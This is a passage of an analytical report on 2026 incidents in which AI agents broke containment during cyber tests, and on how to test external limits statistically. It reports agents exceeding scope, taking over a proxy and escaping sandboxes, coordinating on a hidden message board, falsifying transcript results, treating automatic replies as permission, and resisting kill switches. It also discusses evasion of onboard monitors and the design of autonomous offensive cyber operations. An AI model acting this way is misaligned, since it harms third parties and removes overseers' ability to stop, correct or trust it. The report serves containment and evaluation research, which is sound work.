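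The attack was probably too slow for a rate limit like the one in the 40-machine test to have made much difference. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions over 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds. The test allows 110 requests in that time, though one action may involve several requests.

The actions were also spread unevenly over time, with 7,677 of them on Saturday 11 July, according to noze. Several of Hugging Face's security systems raised signals, but nobody combined them or gave them a high enough priority as the attack built up. A post-mortem that Hugging Face's responders reviewed adds that each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation, according to an article one of its authors wrote for the training company SANS.

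A system that used a language model to sort and connect alerts eventually detected the intrusion, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Weak signals can be strong evidence when combined. Suppose each kind of alert is three times as likely during an attack as on an ordinary day, and the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000. One alert raises that chance to only 0.3 per cent, but six independent alerts multiply the odds by 3⁶, or 729, and raise it to about 42 per cent. As with tripwires, alerts that share a cause would raise it less.

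### What OpenAI and Hugging Face repaired

OpenAI's responders removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI then removed the package proxy from the test environment. High-risk agents must now run inside virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls, and technical controls are meant to stop them from changing their own network limits. OpenAI is also adding tripwires and software that monitors the agents' reasoning.

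The most useful change may be the new rule that staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the run. The rule still depends on a stop that works, and the automatic stop failed in OpenAI's September incident.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that its production software and instructions can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Both claims come from OpenAI's own tests after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough at this scale, because about 700 agents joined the attack and such a reduction could still leave about seven.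 A single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first way to extract data from Hugging Face.

Hugging Face closed the two routes through its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected computers and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Responders struggled to tell leftover test code from malware, so they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies, according to SANS. Rebuilding is expensive, but it avoids having to find every implant.

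### Anthropic's open test environments

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its agents, meant to attack simulated targets, got into weakly protected real systems. One also published a malicious package to the public library from which Python programmers install software. The agents' instructions described an offline exercise, but an outside company had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the internet. The models' usual cyber safeguards were switched off, as in OpenAI's tests. This account comes from Raftari, who relies on Anthropic's statements and Reuters' reporting.

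Both the staff and the agents wrongly assumed that the environment matched its description. Some agents believed every target was simulated, so they took evidence of a real company for part of the exercise. One internal research model recognised that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic blamed the other models' behaviour partly on motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow goal. The models' judgement therefore contributed to the harm, but a working network limit would have prevented it whatever the models believed.

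Anthropic looked for such incidents by reviewing stored records of 141,006 test sessions. This first review missed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it only after examining sessions that the first review had left out, and disclosed it on 9 September, at least seven months after it happened. The agent's run would have ended long before the disclosure.

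Checking a sample would have been even less reliable. If each of the first three incidents occupied one session, a random sample of 1,000 sessions would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including any of them. A review for rare events has to cover every session, and someone has to compare the list of reviewed sessions with an independent list of the sessions that ran.

After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It also engaged METR to investigate independently. Anthropic has since described checks of each environment before a test begins, stronger isolation for high-risk tests, and classifiers that can block a tool call, end the task and alert a person. It also checks that tasks are solvable and gives the agents explicit instructions about scope. The check before a test addresses the original mistake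 most directly. For example, a small program inside the environment could try to contact an outside server that the operator owns, and the test would start only if the attempt failed. The program should repeat the attempt during the run because the configuration may change.

### Google's three organisations

In May 2026, Irregular, a company that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity evaluation of Google's Gemini. The environment was supposed to be closed, but it too had an internet connection. Gemini entered protected systems at three real organisations. In one case, a fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Gemini guessed a password. In the other two, it used credentials it found in public code repositories.

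Two assumptions were wrong: that the environment was closed and that a name was enough to identify a target. The case also shows that a login offers little protection when working passwords are public. A gate that checked each target's identity before any login could have stopped all three accesses, as could a rule limiting the agent to credentials issued for the test.

The earliest reported sign that something was wrong came from the model. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases, and that it had believed the websites were within the scope of its test. If so, the model's judgement limited the harm, but only after it had entered the websites. Most of OpenAI's agents did worse. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board before the Hugging Face attack soon joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was out of scope.

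Google did not publicly disclose the accesses at first, reportedly because it judged that they had not damaged the companies. Reuters and the Guardian made them public in September. Raftari could find no technical report from Google, so the claim that Gemini stopped rests on Google's own statements. Nobody outside Google has established how long Gemini was in the companies' systems or what it read. The affected organisations have received notice, but that does not fix the test environment.

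### The UK institute's unsanctioned actions

The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't escape from anything. They used that access in ways they weren't supposed to, which in the manifest's terms means they exceeded their authority while staying within their reach.

Such a test rests on the false assumption that an agent with an open connection will use it only for its task. Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent, but with a sample of this size the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 4 to 14 per cent. That figure applies only to this test, because it depends on the tasks, the models and what the institute counted as unsanctioned. Wijk and colleagues cite the institute's report as evidence that other companies' agents have also built improvised message boards. OpenAI has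 described the incident as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

A network gate that allows the whole internet can't stop actions like these. If the task needs the open web, the relay can still hold actions that change something, such as creating an account or posting a message.

### Applying the four tests

Only the OpenAI case provides evidence on whether agents can *alter a control*, and it shows that they can. The agents took over the proxy that was supposed to limit them. On 19 July they also opened new network entrances to part of OpenAI's research environment, which could have exposed it to the internet.

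The agents may also have altered the records. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors use. But Wijk and colleagues found false results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print one word, but the transcript shows another. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors use records other than these transcripts. The false entries were small trials, and the agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts, so the tampering probably didn't change the overall account of the attack. Still, an operator should not rely on a record of results that comes only from a computer the agent might control. In the 40-machine test, the gate's separate log would show whether the traffic matched the recorded results.

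OpenAI's agents also bypassed a working control. On 9 July, an agent that had taken over its virtual machine tried to reach the internet directly, but the outbound controls blocked it. It then got out through the proxy. The agents in the Anthropic and Google cases did not need to do this because the way out was already open.

In at least two of the cases, agents found other ways to get access that a control had withheld. Gemini used a guessed password and published credentials, and OpenAI's agents used published credentials and others they took from Hugging Face. Revoking everything OpenAI had issued to its agents would not have disabled any of these credentials.

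In the three company cases, harm came before the control acted. The delay ranged from a short time in Google's case, if its account is right, to more than a week in OpenAI's. In Anthropic's January incident, no control seems to have acted until someone read the records. The UK institute could count the 19 actions only after they had happened, and whether they harmed anyone depends on what each one did.

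### Defeated, absent and ignored controls

In most of these cases, either there was no control to defeat or an alarm didn't lead to a stop, so those failures are not evidence that outside limits fail against capable agents.

| Failure | Examples | Evidence about adaptive agents |
|---|---|---|
| An agent defeated the control | OpenAI's virtual machines, the proxy's permission checks and the rebuilt proxy | Strong, for those particular controls |
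| The control was absent | Separation between runs in OpenAI's proxy, network isolation in the Anthropic and Google tests | Very little |
| People did not act on the alarm | OpenAI's warnings of 26 May and 27 June | Very little about the alarm, which had worked |

The message board falls in the second row. Wijk and colleagues point out that the proxy's software was apparently not designed to keep its users apart. Agents could leave each other notes there because a control was missing, and an ordinary engineer could have noticed that in advance.

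The defeated controls are more worrying. The rebuilt proxy is the clearest example of adaptation, because agents found other flaws just after OpenAI had closed the ones it knew about. On 6 July, the proxy refused three attempts to reach outside addresses. Anyone who stopped testing that afternoon would have concluded that the repair worked, but agents had found the other flaws by 8 July. On 9 July, two agents independently took over the virtual machines around their sandboxes.

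Some agents were also willing to ruin their own chances at a task to learn something for the others, and agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers among those with little budget left. The earlier calculation for 100 independent runs may therefore be too optimistic, because hundreds of agents could learn what to try next from even a failed attempt through the message board.

Some controls held for as long as anyone recorded. One of OpenAI's agents obtained a credential from a Hugging Face worker and tried to use it to list other parts of the system and read their secrets. Hugging Face's permission checks blocked both attempts because the credential covered only that worker's own computer and task. Another agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but nobody merged it and it never reached production. Hugging Face ended the agents' work there by cutting off access.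 The narrow credential is perhaps the most encouraging of these controls, since it held against an agent that had the credential and was looking for more access. But other agents in the same attack had already found the shared credential with administrator rights, and the narrow credential did not limit them.

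## Testing the limits against an agent that adapts

Three refused attempts were weak evidence that OpenAI had repaired its package proxy. A control that lets an agent through one time in five would still refuse three attempts in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). To find out beforehand whether a limit will hold, an operator has to direct a capable agent to attack it far more than three times.

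### Stating the bound and the stop rules

The bound has to be specific enough to check against a log, because a bound like "stay in scope" would leave too much to argue about afterwards. For the 40-machine test, the operator might write that no traffic from the tool machine reaches any address except the 40, and that nothing on the tool machine logs in to the relay, the gate or the log machine.

The agent should normally get the same statement. In the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test that produced 19 unsanctioned actions, the agents' prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. But according to OpenAI, the prompt didn't explain how the agents could use their open internet connection, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. With a vague prompt, it's hard to tell whether an agent ignored the bound or misread it. A gate should refuse the traffic either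 way, so it's also worth leaving the bound out of the prompt in some runs.

The operator should decide before testing what ends a single run, such as any contact with a real outside address, and what ends the whole test. Raftari asks evaluators to register their stop conditions and main outcomes in advance. Suppose a control fails in 1 per cent of runs, and the team dismisses each breach as a fluke, repairs nothing and restarts the count. The team will still eventually get 300 clean runs in a row, after about 1,940 runs on average. Restarting the count is reasonable after a repair, because the team is then testing a different control, but the results should still list the breach.

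A stop rule can depend on the results as long as the team sets the rule in advance and accounts for it in the statistics. AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

### A closed copy of the environment

Raftari's proposed test environment contains simulated company services, invented identities, planted weaknesses and decoy outside websites. It has a separate control plane and no route to any real public system. It reproduces the kinds of failure that occurred in 2026, not the exact flaws. For the 40-machine test, the operator would copy the relay, tool machine, gate and issuer exactly, because those are the parts being tested, and could use a handful of targets with made-up customers.

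Testing a copy can also reveal faults in the original system. AISI spent two weeks using a range of models to search a staging version of its own research platform. The search uncovered several real problems, including a previously unknown misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

The test copy needs a stronger barrier around it than the control being tested. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could break out of a container. Each container ran inside a virtual machine so that an agent that escaped would still be confined. During development, models found four unplanned ways out. Two worked because someone had left default login details in the virtual machine.

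The copy should also reveal as little as possible about who runs it. In another test, AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent named the institute, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can do this may also work out that it is in a test and behave better than usual.

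### A reason to cross the bound

An agent with an easy permitted route to its goal may never test the limit, so a clean run doesn't show whether the limit works. Some tasks should therefore be impossible to complete within the scope. In the copy of the 40-machine test, the operator could put the target file on the payroll server, which is out of scope.

Raftari would vary five things: whether the task is solvable, the budget of time and computing power, the range of tools, whether agents can share stored information, and whether the environment matches its description. With two settings for each, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Running each combination ten times makes 320 runs, enough to show roughly which settings matter most, but ten runs are too few to give a good estimate of how often a control fails in any one combination.

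The test budget should be at least as large as the budget in the real operation. Marchand and colleagues found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so each tenfold increase in the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. They warn that a weakness no agent exploited on a small budget may still be exploitable.

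The operator can test shared memory by giving some agents the notes from earlier runs. These agents start with a list of what the control blocked, as an agent that joined OpenAI's message board late would have.

The operator should also check that the agents kept trying. In Marchand and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 stopped using its tools before its budget ran out in 92.3 per cent of its failed runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 never did. If an agent gives up, the run shows no breach, but that result reflects the agent's persistence more than the strength of the control.

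### A sealed network and one left open

Raftari proposes testing under two conditions. In the first, the network is sealed, but the testers have planted weaknesses that an agent could find and combine to get out. In the second, the testers tell the agent that it is offline, but it can reach a controlled decoy network. The agent should notice the contradiction, stop and report it. The first condition resembles OpenAI's case, and the second resembles Anthropic's and Google's.

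The open network tests whether the agent stopped and whether another control would have stopped it, and an operator should record these results separately. For example, the operator could deliberately misconfigure the gate and check whether the relay still refuses commands aimed at outside addresses. If the agent reports the open route every time instead of using it, the relay is never tested, so some runs should use an agent instructed to take the route.

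Raftari adds comparison tasks, including some where the network is open and the instructions describe it correctly, and some that the agent should decline immediately. Without these tasks, an agent that stops at every surprise would get a perfect score but be useless for penetration testing.

The results should record effects, such as addresses contacted, secrets read, privileges gained and the time from alert to working stop. Raftari judges success by whether harmful effects remain bounded even when the model keeps searching for a way through, not by how courteously it behaves.

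### Tests of what agents can do

In an *ability* test, testers tell the agent to break a limit and record whether it succeeds. In an *inclination* test, they give it some other job and record whether it breaks the limit without being told to. To find out whether an externally enforced limit will hold, an operator mostly needs ability tests, because such a limit is supposed to work even when the agent tries its hardest to break it.

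SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark by Marchand and colleagues, measures an agent's ability to escape from a container. Each of its 18 scenarios has a known weakness in the software that manages groups of containers, the software that runs a single container, or the operating system's kernel. The agent knows that it has to escape, but not which weakness the team planted. It succeeds by reading a file that it can reach only by escaping.

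In the first round, published in March 2026, each model had five attempts at each scenario, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their attempts, and many attempts cost only around a dollar. Both did well on the easiest scenarios, many of which reproduce common configuration mistakes. They escaped in 40 per cent of attempts at the middle difficulty level and in none at the two hardest levels.

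The gap at the top closed within about two months. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. It had 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as the earlier models, so the larger budget may explain part of the improvement. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the agent crashed its own sandbox. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it would end the agent's work and attract attention, but it may still disrupt an operator's other services on the same host.

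They conclude that ordinary container isolation is insufficient by default. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, but the September 2026 report that Schneier quoted suggests that an ordinary one may not be enough either. Its author set GPT-5.6-Cyber against off-the-shelf virtual machines and wrote that how often it succeeded "removed all doubt". One of Schneier's readers quoted a passage giving the result for Firecracker, virtual-machine software built to expose as little as possible to attack. The agent locked up the machine but did not escape, although it might have with more time.

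Another reader, citing a maintainer of the affected software, reported that one of the flaws was in a feature that only Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 needed. An operator should therefore remove unused features and then test the exact configuration, because a result for one virtual machine may not apply to another.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the newest result, in which AISI tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, the whole network of a simulated research company. The network had no planted route for an attacker, and the agents had to take administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that went to completion, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The median run took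 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, so both medians would fit into a 48-hour test.

Twelve successes out of 12 imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 per cent under those conditions. But the conditions helped the agents. No security team responded to the attack, some Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the agents access to internal systems that AISI had meant to be unreachable at the start. Zero Energy therefore gives little evidence about whether a working gate or an alert security team would have stopped them.

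Not every hardened system is breached. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on challenges that can require discovering a new flaw. Astra did better than Sol and found several previously unknown flaws, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level.

### Tests of what agents choose to do

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested whether the model would attack targets outside its scope. The test involved a *supply-chain attack*, which puts malicious code into software that other people install. The targets were simulated, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that AISI showed Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, which gave it a reason to look elsewhere.

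Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

These figures mostly measure inclination, but they also depend on ability, because a model has to be good enough to finish the attack. GPT-5.5's zero may therefore partly reflect a lack of skill.

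Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so a test that gave points for asking could have ranked Astra as the safest of the three.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the models the other way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Both findings could be right, because a model may behave well on ordinary coding and badly when a hacking task has stalled. A hacking test resembles AISI's simulation more closely than OpenAI's, so Northgate should give AISI's result more weight. In a later note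 on the card, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

The card also describes a test of whether the same model would cross a bound and whether it could. OpenAI placed an isolated storage service with a planted flag within reach of agents taking ExploitGym. Astra seldom attacked the service unprompted, but it could do so successfully when OpenAI told it to. An operator who saw only the unprompted runs could easily have concluded that the service was secure.

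Other inclination tests suggest that crossing bounds is common. AISI counts any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action in pursuit of the goal as cheating, and it found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests. In Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors*, agents doing routine office work for a fictional company sometimes turned to hacking.

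A drawback of all these tests is that the model may realise it is being tested. AISI calls this the main limitation of its Astra simulation, and Transformer describes Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated. This matters less in a test of ability, because the agent is told to attack and usually has no reason to hold back.

The two kinds of result combine as

P(breach) = P(agent tries) × P(control fails, given that it tries)

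If an agent tries to breach a limit in 30 per cent of runs and the gate fails in 1 per cent of those, the breach rate is 0.3 per cent. The operator can choose and repair the gate, but the chance that the agent tries may change with every new model. It is safer to assume that the agent always tries and measure only how often the gate fails.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a control fails in a fraction *p* of runs. The chance of seeing *n* clean runs anyway is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a breach rate of *p* or more with 95 per cent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 per cent, so

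n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For *p* = 0.01 this gives 299 runs. As a shortcut, *n* clean runs put the breach rate below about 3/*n*. The operator can still meet the goal after a single breach, but a plan that allows for one requires more runs.

| Breach rate to rule out | Runs needed with no breach | Runs needed with one breach |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 | 46 |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

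Ability tests usually have far fewer runs. AISI's published results for Mythos Preview on individual hacking challenges average five runs per model. This is sensible for testing whether a model can do something at all, because one success is enough to show that it can. But five failures out of five are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45 per cent. The zero success rates at the hardest levels of SandboxEscapeBench were stronger evidence when pooled, but they ruled out very little for any one scenario.

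Running a 48-hour test 299 times would take almost 600 days one run at a time, or about 20 days with 30 copies running in parallel. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, $168, the model alone would cost about $50,000. An operator can save a lot by testing the gate or the issuer separately in short runs and keeping full-length runs for the complete system.

A good control may also fail the test by bad luck. If the true breach rate is 0.5 per cent, half the permitted figure, the chance of 299 clean runs is only about 22 per cent. An operator who wants a reasonable chance of passing needs either a control much better than the target or a larger test that allows a few breaches.

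Whether a 1 per cent breach rate is low enough depends on how many runs will follow. Northgate might accept it for a single job, but a company that runs 1,200 agents at once should expect about 12 breaches.

### Runs that share memory

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but runs that share memory are not. Suppose the operator has 300 clean runs, in 30 groups of ten agents that read each other's notes. If the first agent in a group decides that the gate can't be breached and writes this down, the other nine may not test it. In the worst case the operator has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound on the breach rate is about 10 per cent, not 1 per cent.

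Memory can also help the agents, as it did at OpenAI. If the real agents will share notes, 300 clean runs by agents that each start without any notes are independent, but they don't test the limits under the conditions the real agents will work in.

The solution is to count each whole operation as one trial. If four agents with a shared store of notes will carry out the 40-machine test, one trial is the full test by all four, and a breach by any of them counts. Showing that fewer than 1 per cent of such operations breach the bound takes 299 trials, or 1,196 agent runs. Between trials, the operator has to wipe every place where notes could survive, including caches, folder names and the targets' own databases. If the real agents will keep their memory between jobs, each trial should start with a store of notes about the same controls.

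### What layers add

A result of 1 per cent for one control may be tolerable if others stand behind it. Suppose a forbidden request must get past the relay, the gate and a check on the payroll server, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or once in a thousand. Testing this figure directly would take about 3,000 clean runs, whereas 29 clean runs are enough to show that one control fails less than one time in ten. It's tempting to test each control 29 times and multiply.

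Multiplying works only if nothing can defeat all three at once. Suppose they all fetch the manifest from the same server, and the agent manages to alter it in one run out of 20. Then

P(all fail) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

or 5.1 per cent, about 51 times as high. Halving the failure rate of each of the three controls would lower this only to 5.0 per cent. Reducing the server's failure rate to one in a hundred would lower it to 1.1 per cent. An operator with several layers should therefore look first for whatever they share, such as a login service, a clock or an administrator's password.

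The agent's skill can also make controls fail together. If one run in ten happens to find a technique that defeats all three controls, and the other nine defeat none, each control fails in one run in ten, and all three fail in that same run. This seems a real danger with an adaptive agent, especially if all three controls run on the same operating system.

Controls also have to be on the same route for their failure rates to multiply in the operator's favour. If the relay, a wireless connection and a name server each offer a separate way out, the agent needs only one of them to fail. If each holds with probability 0.9, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. Raftari suggests measuring overall strength by either the strength of the weakest layer or the product of all the strengths. For three layers of strength 0.9, these come to 0.9 and about 0.73. The product is the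 chance that every layer holds, so it suits separate routes. It is too pessimistic for layers on one route, where only one layer has to hold.

Testing the complete system also provides little evidence about the inner layers, because the agent may never reach them. Raftari would add layers one at a time and then in combination. The operator can also start some runs with the agent already past the outer layer. Mathur reports that AISI will do this in the next version of Zero Energy, with one starting position outside the network and one inside.

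### When a pass expires

A clean result applies only to the model, tools and budget that were tested. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. A pass based on Sol's failures would not have applied to either version of Astra. Newer models aren't always better at escaping, since GPT-5.2 escaped in 27 per cent of its SandboxEscapeBench attempts compared with 50 per cent for the older GPT-5, but an operator can't know whether a new model is better or worse without testing it.

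Changing the tools can have a similar effect. The agents in SandboxEscapeBench had a command line but no web search, and Marchand and colleagues expect that search or a lasting memory might improve their results. When the team told Claude Opus 4.5 which weakness to use, its success on the hard scenarios roughly doubled. A search tool or another agent's notes could supply the same hint. A larger budget gives the agent time to try routes it would otherwise have abandoned.

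A passing test result also becomes less reliable over time, even if the operator changes nothing, because people keep publishing new flaws in existing software. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

The manifest can record the test's date, the versions of the model, harness and controls, the tools, the token budget, the number of agents, and how they share memory. The issuer can then refuse credentials to any run that doesn't match. Repeating 299 runs after every small update would be expensive, so an operator might begin with 29, which will usually reveal a control that now fails more than one time in ten. Until the full test is complete, the operator can claim only that weaker figure.

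## Operations in which the operator cannot stay in contact

Northgate can watch its agent and stop it because the client wants the test and keeps the connections open. An intelligence service inside an adversary's network may have no connection to its agent, or one it doesn't dare to use. The March 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents predicts that states will run such agents without steady contact. If they do, some of the operations where a mistake could do the most harm will lack the gates, leases and stop commands described so far, which is the most serious objection to outside limits.

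### Why an operator might choose silence

The report's main reasons for operating without contact are stealth and deniability. Defenders can notice messages between an agent and its operator and may be able to trace them. Human help, such as setting up new servers after a shutdown, also makes the state behind the operation more likely to be identified. An agent that decides for itself can keep working when communications fail, whereas a conventional implant tends to stall until it gets instructions. A state might also want to place an agent in a network months before a crisis, or in an *air-gapped* network, which has no connection to the outside.

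An operator has much less reason to go silent during a two-day job than during a two-month campaign, because each exchange of messages adds to the risk of exposure. Suppose each exchange has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the operation. With one exchange an hour, the chance of exposure is about 5 per cent over 48 hours and about 76 per cent over 60 days. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and the calculation treats exchanges as independent, whereas defenders who overlook the first may overlook the rest for the same reason.

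The report is mostly about agents that don't exist yet. It roughly extrapolates that they will arrive in about 2028 to 2030, but warns readers not to treat this as a precise forecast. The estimate was made before OpenAI's models took over AISI's Zero Energy network, so the agents may arrive sooner.

### The fail-safes that would travel with the agent

According to the report, once an agent is out of contact, the operator will probably depend mainly on onboard monitors and fail-safes, which are both in-agent limits.

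The monitor would be a second, simpler model that travels with the first. It would read the first model's outputs, check that model's memory for tampering and run occasional tests for unexplained changes in performance. Its higher privileges would let it destroy the whole agent if something looked wrong. An attacker would have to compromise two separate programs, which is harder than compromising one. But the report concedes that none of this gives a robust guarantee, because the monitoring schemes it borrows from rely on a person to check doubtful cases, and no one can be reached during these operations.

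A kill switch is even harder to implement. If it is only an instruction in the agent's prompt, the report predicts that the agent will resist it, because the agent is designed partly to evade shutdown. One alternative is a hidden trigger that only the operator knows. The operator would have to deliver the trigger without revealing who sent it, and remove any description of it from the training data so that the agent couldn't recognise and disable it. The other alternative is automatic self-destruction when the monitor detects tampering.

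A hidden trigger also needs a path into the network, so an operation with a usable kill switch isn't completely out of contact. If the path is one-way, the agent doesn't have to send anything, but the operator can't confirm that the agent has stopped.

The report recommends that automatic fail-safes err on the side of ending the operation, since losing control would probably be much worse than missing an objective. But a fail-safe with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each day would destroy about 45 per cent of well-behaved agents within 60 days. Cutting the rate to 0.1 per cent reduces the loss to about 6 per cent, but a less sensitive fail-safe will usually miss more real problems. An operator who keeps losing well-behaved agents will be tempted to accept that risk.

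Even a good fail-safe leaves a lot of risk if there are many agents. Suppose a state sends out 1,000 agents, 1 in 100 goes astray, and the fail-safe stops 95 per cent of those that do. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one stray agent keeps going is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or 39 per cent, and with no link, nobody could call it back. The report itself describes many of its proposed safeguards as immature or untested.

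### How much of the agent has to travel

The opposing case starts with the size of the models. Llama 3.1-405B, a large open model, takes up about 812 gigabytes, roughly 225,000 times the size of the main file of the 2017 worm WannaCry. At 10 megabits a second, the worm would take about 3 seconds to copy and the model about 7.5 days. The report estimates that the first models good enough for these campaigns will need tens to hundreds of top-end data-centre chips to run. Few targets have that many to spare, and their owners would probably notice the extra load.

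This reply is fairly strong today but may weaken. A compressed model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 3.8 gigabytes, which would cross the same connection in about 51 minutes. Such models are much less capable than the large ones, but the report cites research in which smaller models with specialised software attacked networks better than larger models without it. However, many industrial networks have no computer that could run even a small model, and an attacker may not want to leave a valuable model where defenders could find it.

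An operator can also keep the model on its own systems. In this arrangement, which the report also describes, a small program on the target gathers information and carries out commands while the model does the reasoning remotely. For operations that people direct, the report recommends keeping models in highly secure data centres wherever possible, partly to prevent theft or tampering. The operator can then also keep the relay and the credential issuer on its own systems, between the model and the link to the target, which restores most of the external limits. The expectation that an agent will be out of contact therefore applies best to agents that a state deliberately sends to operate alone.

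The third reply is that any software sent into the hostile network doesn't need to make choices. For many operations, according to the report, models that stay on the operator's systems could write code in advance for the situations they expect. That code can't reinterpret its target list or look for a way around its stop date, so the operator doesn't have to contain an adaptive agent inside the hostile network. Its limits can still be badly drawn, as Stuxnet's loose control on spreading showed, so a fixed tool sent into a hostile network should have no ability to copy itself.

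These replies answer the objection for penetration tests, spying on internet-connected networks, and disruption of known machines at a known time. The objection still stands when an agent must adapt inside an air-gapped network, when it must stay hidden for months and act after communication links are lost, or when a single traced message would be worse for the operator than failure. In those cases, the operator has to choose between a fixed tool, an agent that nobody can recall, and not going ahead.

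### Three designs on a hostile network

Suppose a state at war wants to disrupt 40 machines in an enemy's military supply network within 48 hours. The numbers are the same as in Northgate's test, but the enemy hasn't agreed to anything. It owns the computers and their clocks, and it can jam or cut the operator's link to the AI.

| Design | When contact fails | What jamming gains the enemy | What capture gains the enemy | What the operator gives up |
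|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model at home, live link | The forward tool finishes its command and waits | A pause for as long as the jamming lasts | A small program, and a chance to send the model false results | Stealth, some speed and all air-gapped targets |
| Agent sent forward under a lease | The agent works until the lease lapses | A stop at the lapse, if something enforces it | The agent's model, notes and target list | Some stealth and the secrecy of the model |
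| Agent sent forward with no link | Nothing changes | Nothing | The same, plus the fail-safes to study | Any chance to observe, correct or recall the agent |

The first design depends on a forward tool that does nothing without a fresh, signed command. The tool should hold only the public key that checks signatures, so that an enemy who captures it can't issue commands to other tools. Each command should expire quickly so that the enemy can't record it and send it later. The enemy may also find the tool, leave it running and send back fake pages to mislead the model. The relay can't detect that from the commands alone, but it can still refuse commands that target anything outside the 40 machines. It should also refuse commands that target the operator's own systems, because the report describes a hypothetical case in which an enemy takes over a command channel and turns an agent against them.

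In the 40-machine test, the host computer enforced the lease. In these operations, the host belongs to the enemy, and the agent may have taken control of it. A timer inside the agent would be no more reliable than Stuxnet's stop date, because whoever controls the machine can set its clock back.

A lease constrains an agent on a hostile network only if each renewal supplies something the agent needs and can't find locally. For example, a small agent might rely on a larger model run by the operator for difficult steps, or receive its tools one stage at a time. When the lease lapses, the agent receives nothing more, but it keeps everything it already has. If it finds another capable model on the enemy's network, the cutoff may not matter much. The operator could instead plant a device with its own protected timer, but someone would have to carry it there and the enemy might capture it.

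When an agent has no link to its operator, jamming is useless and capture becomes the main danger. An enemy who studies one captured agent may learn what triggers the others to destroy themselves, and imitate that trigger across the whole network. That would end the operation without much harm. It would be much worse if the enemy removed the fail-safe and sent the agent against the operator or a third country.

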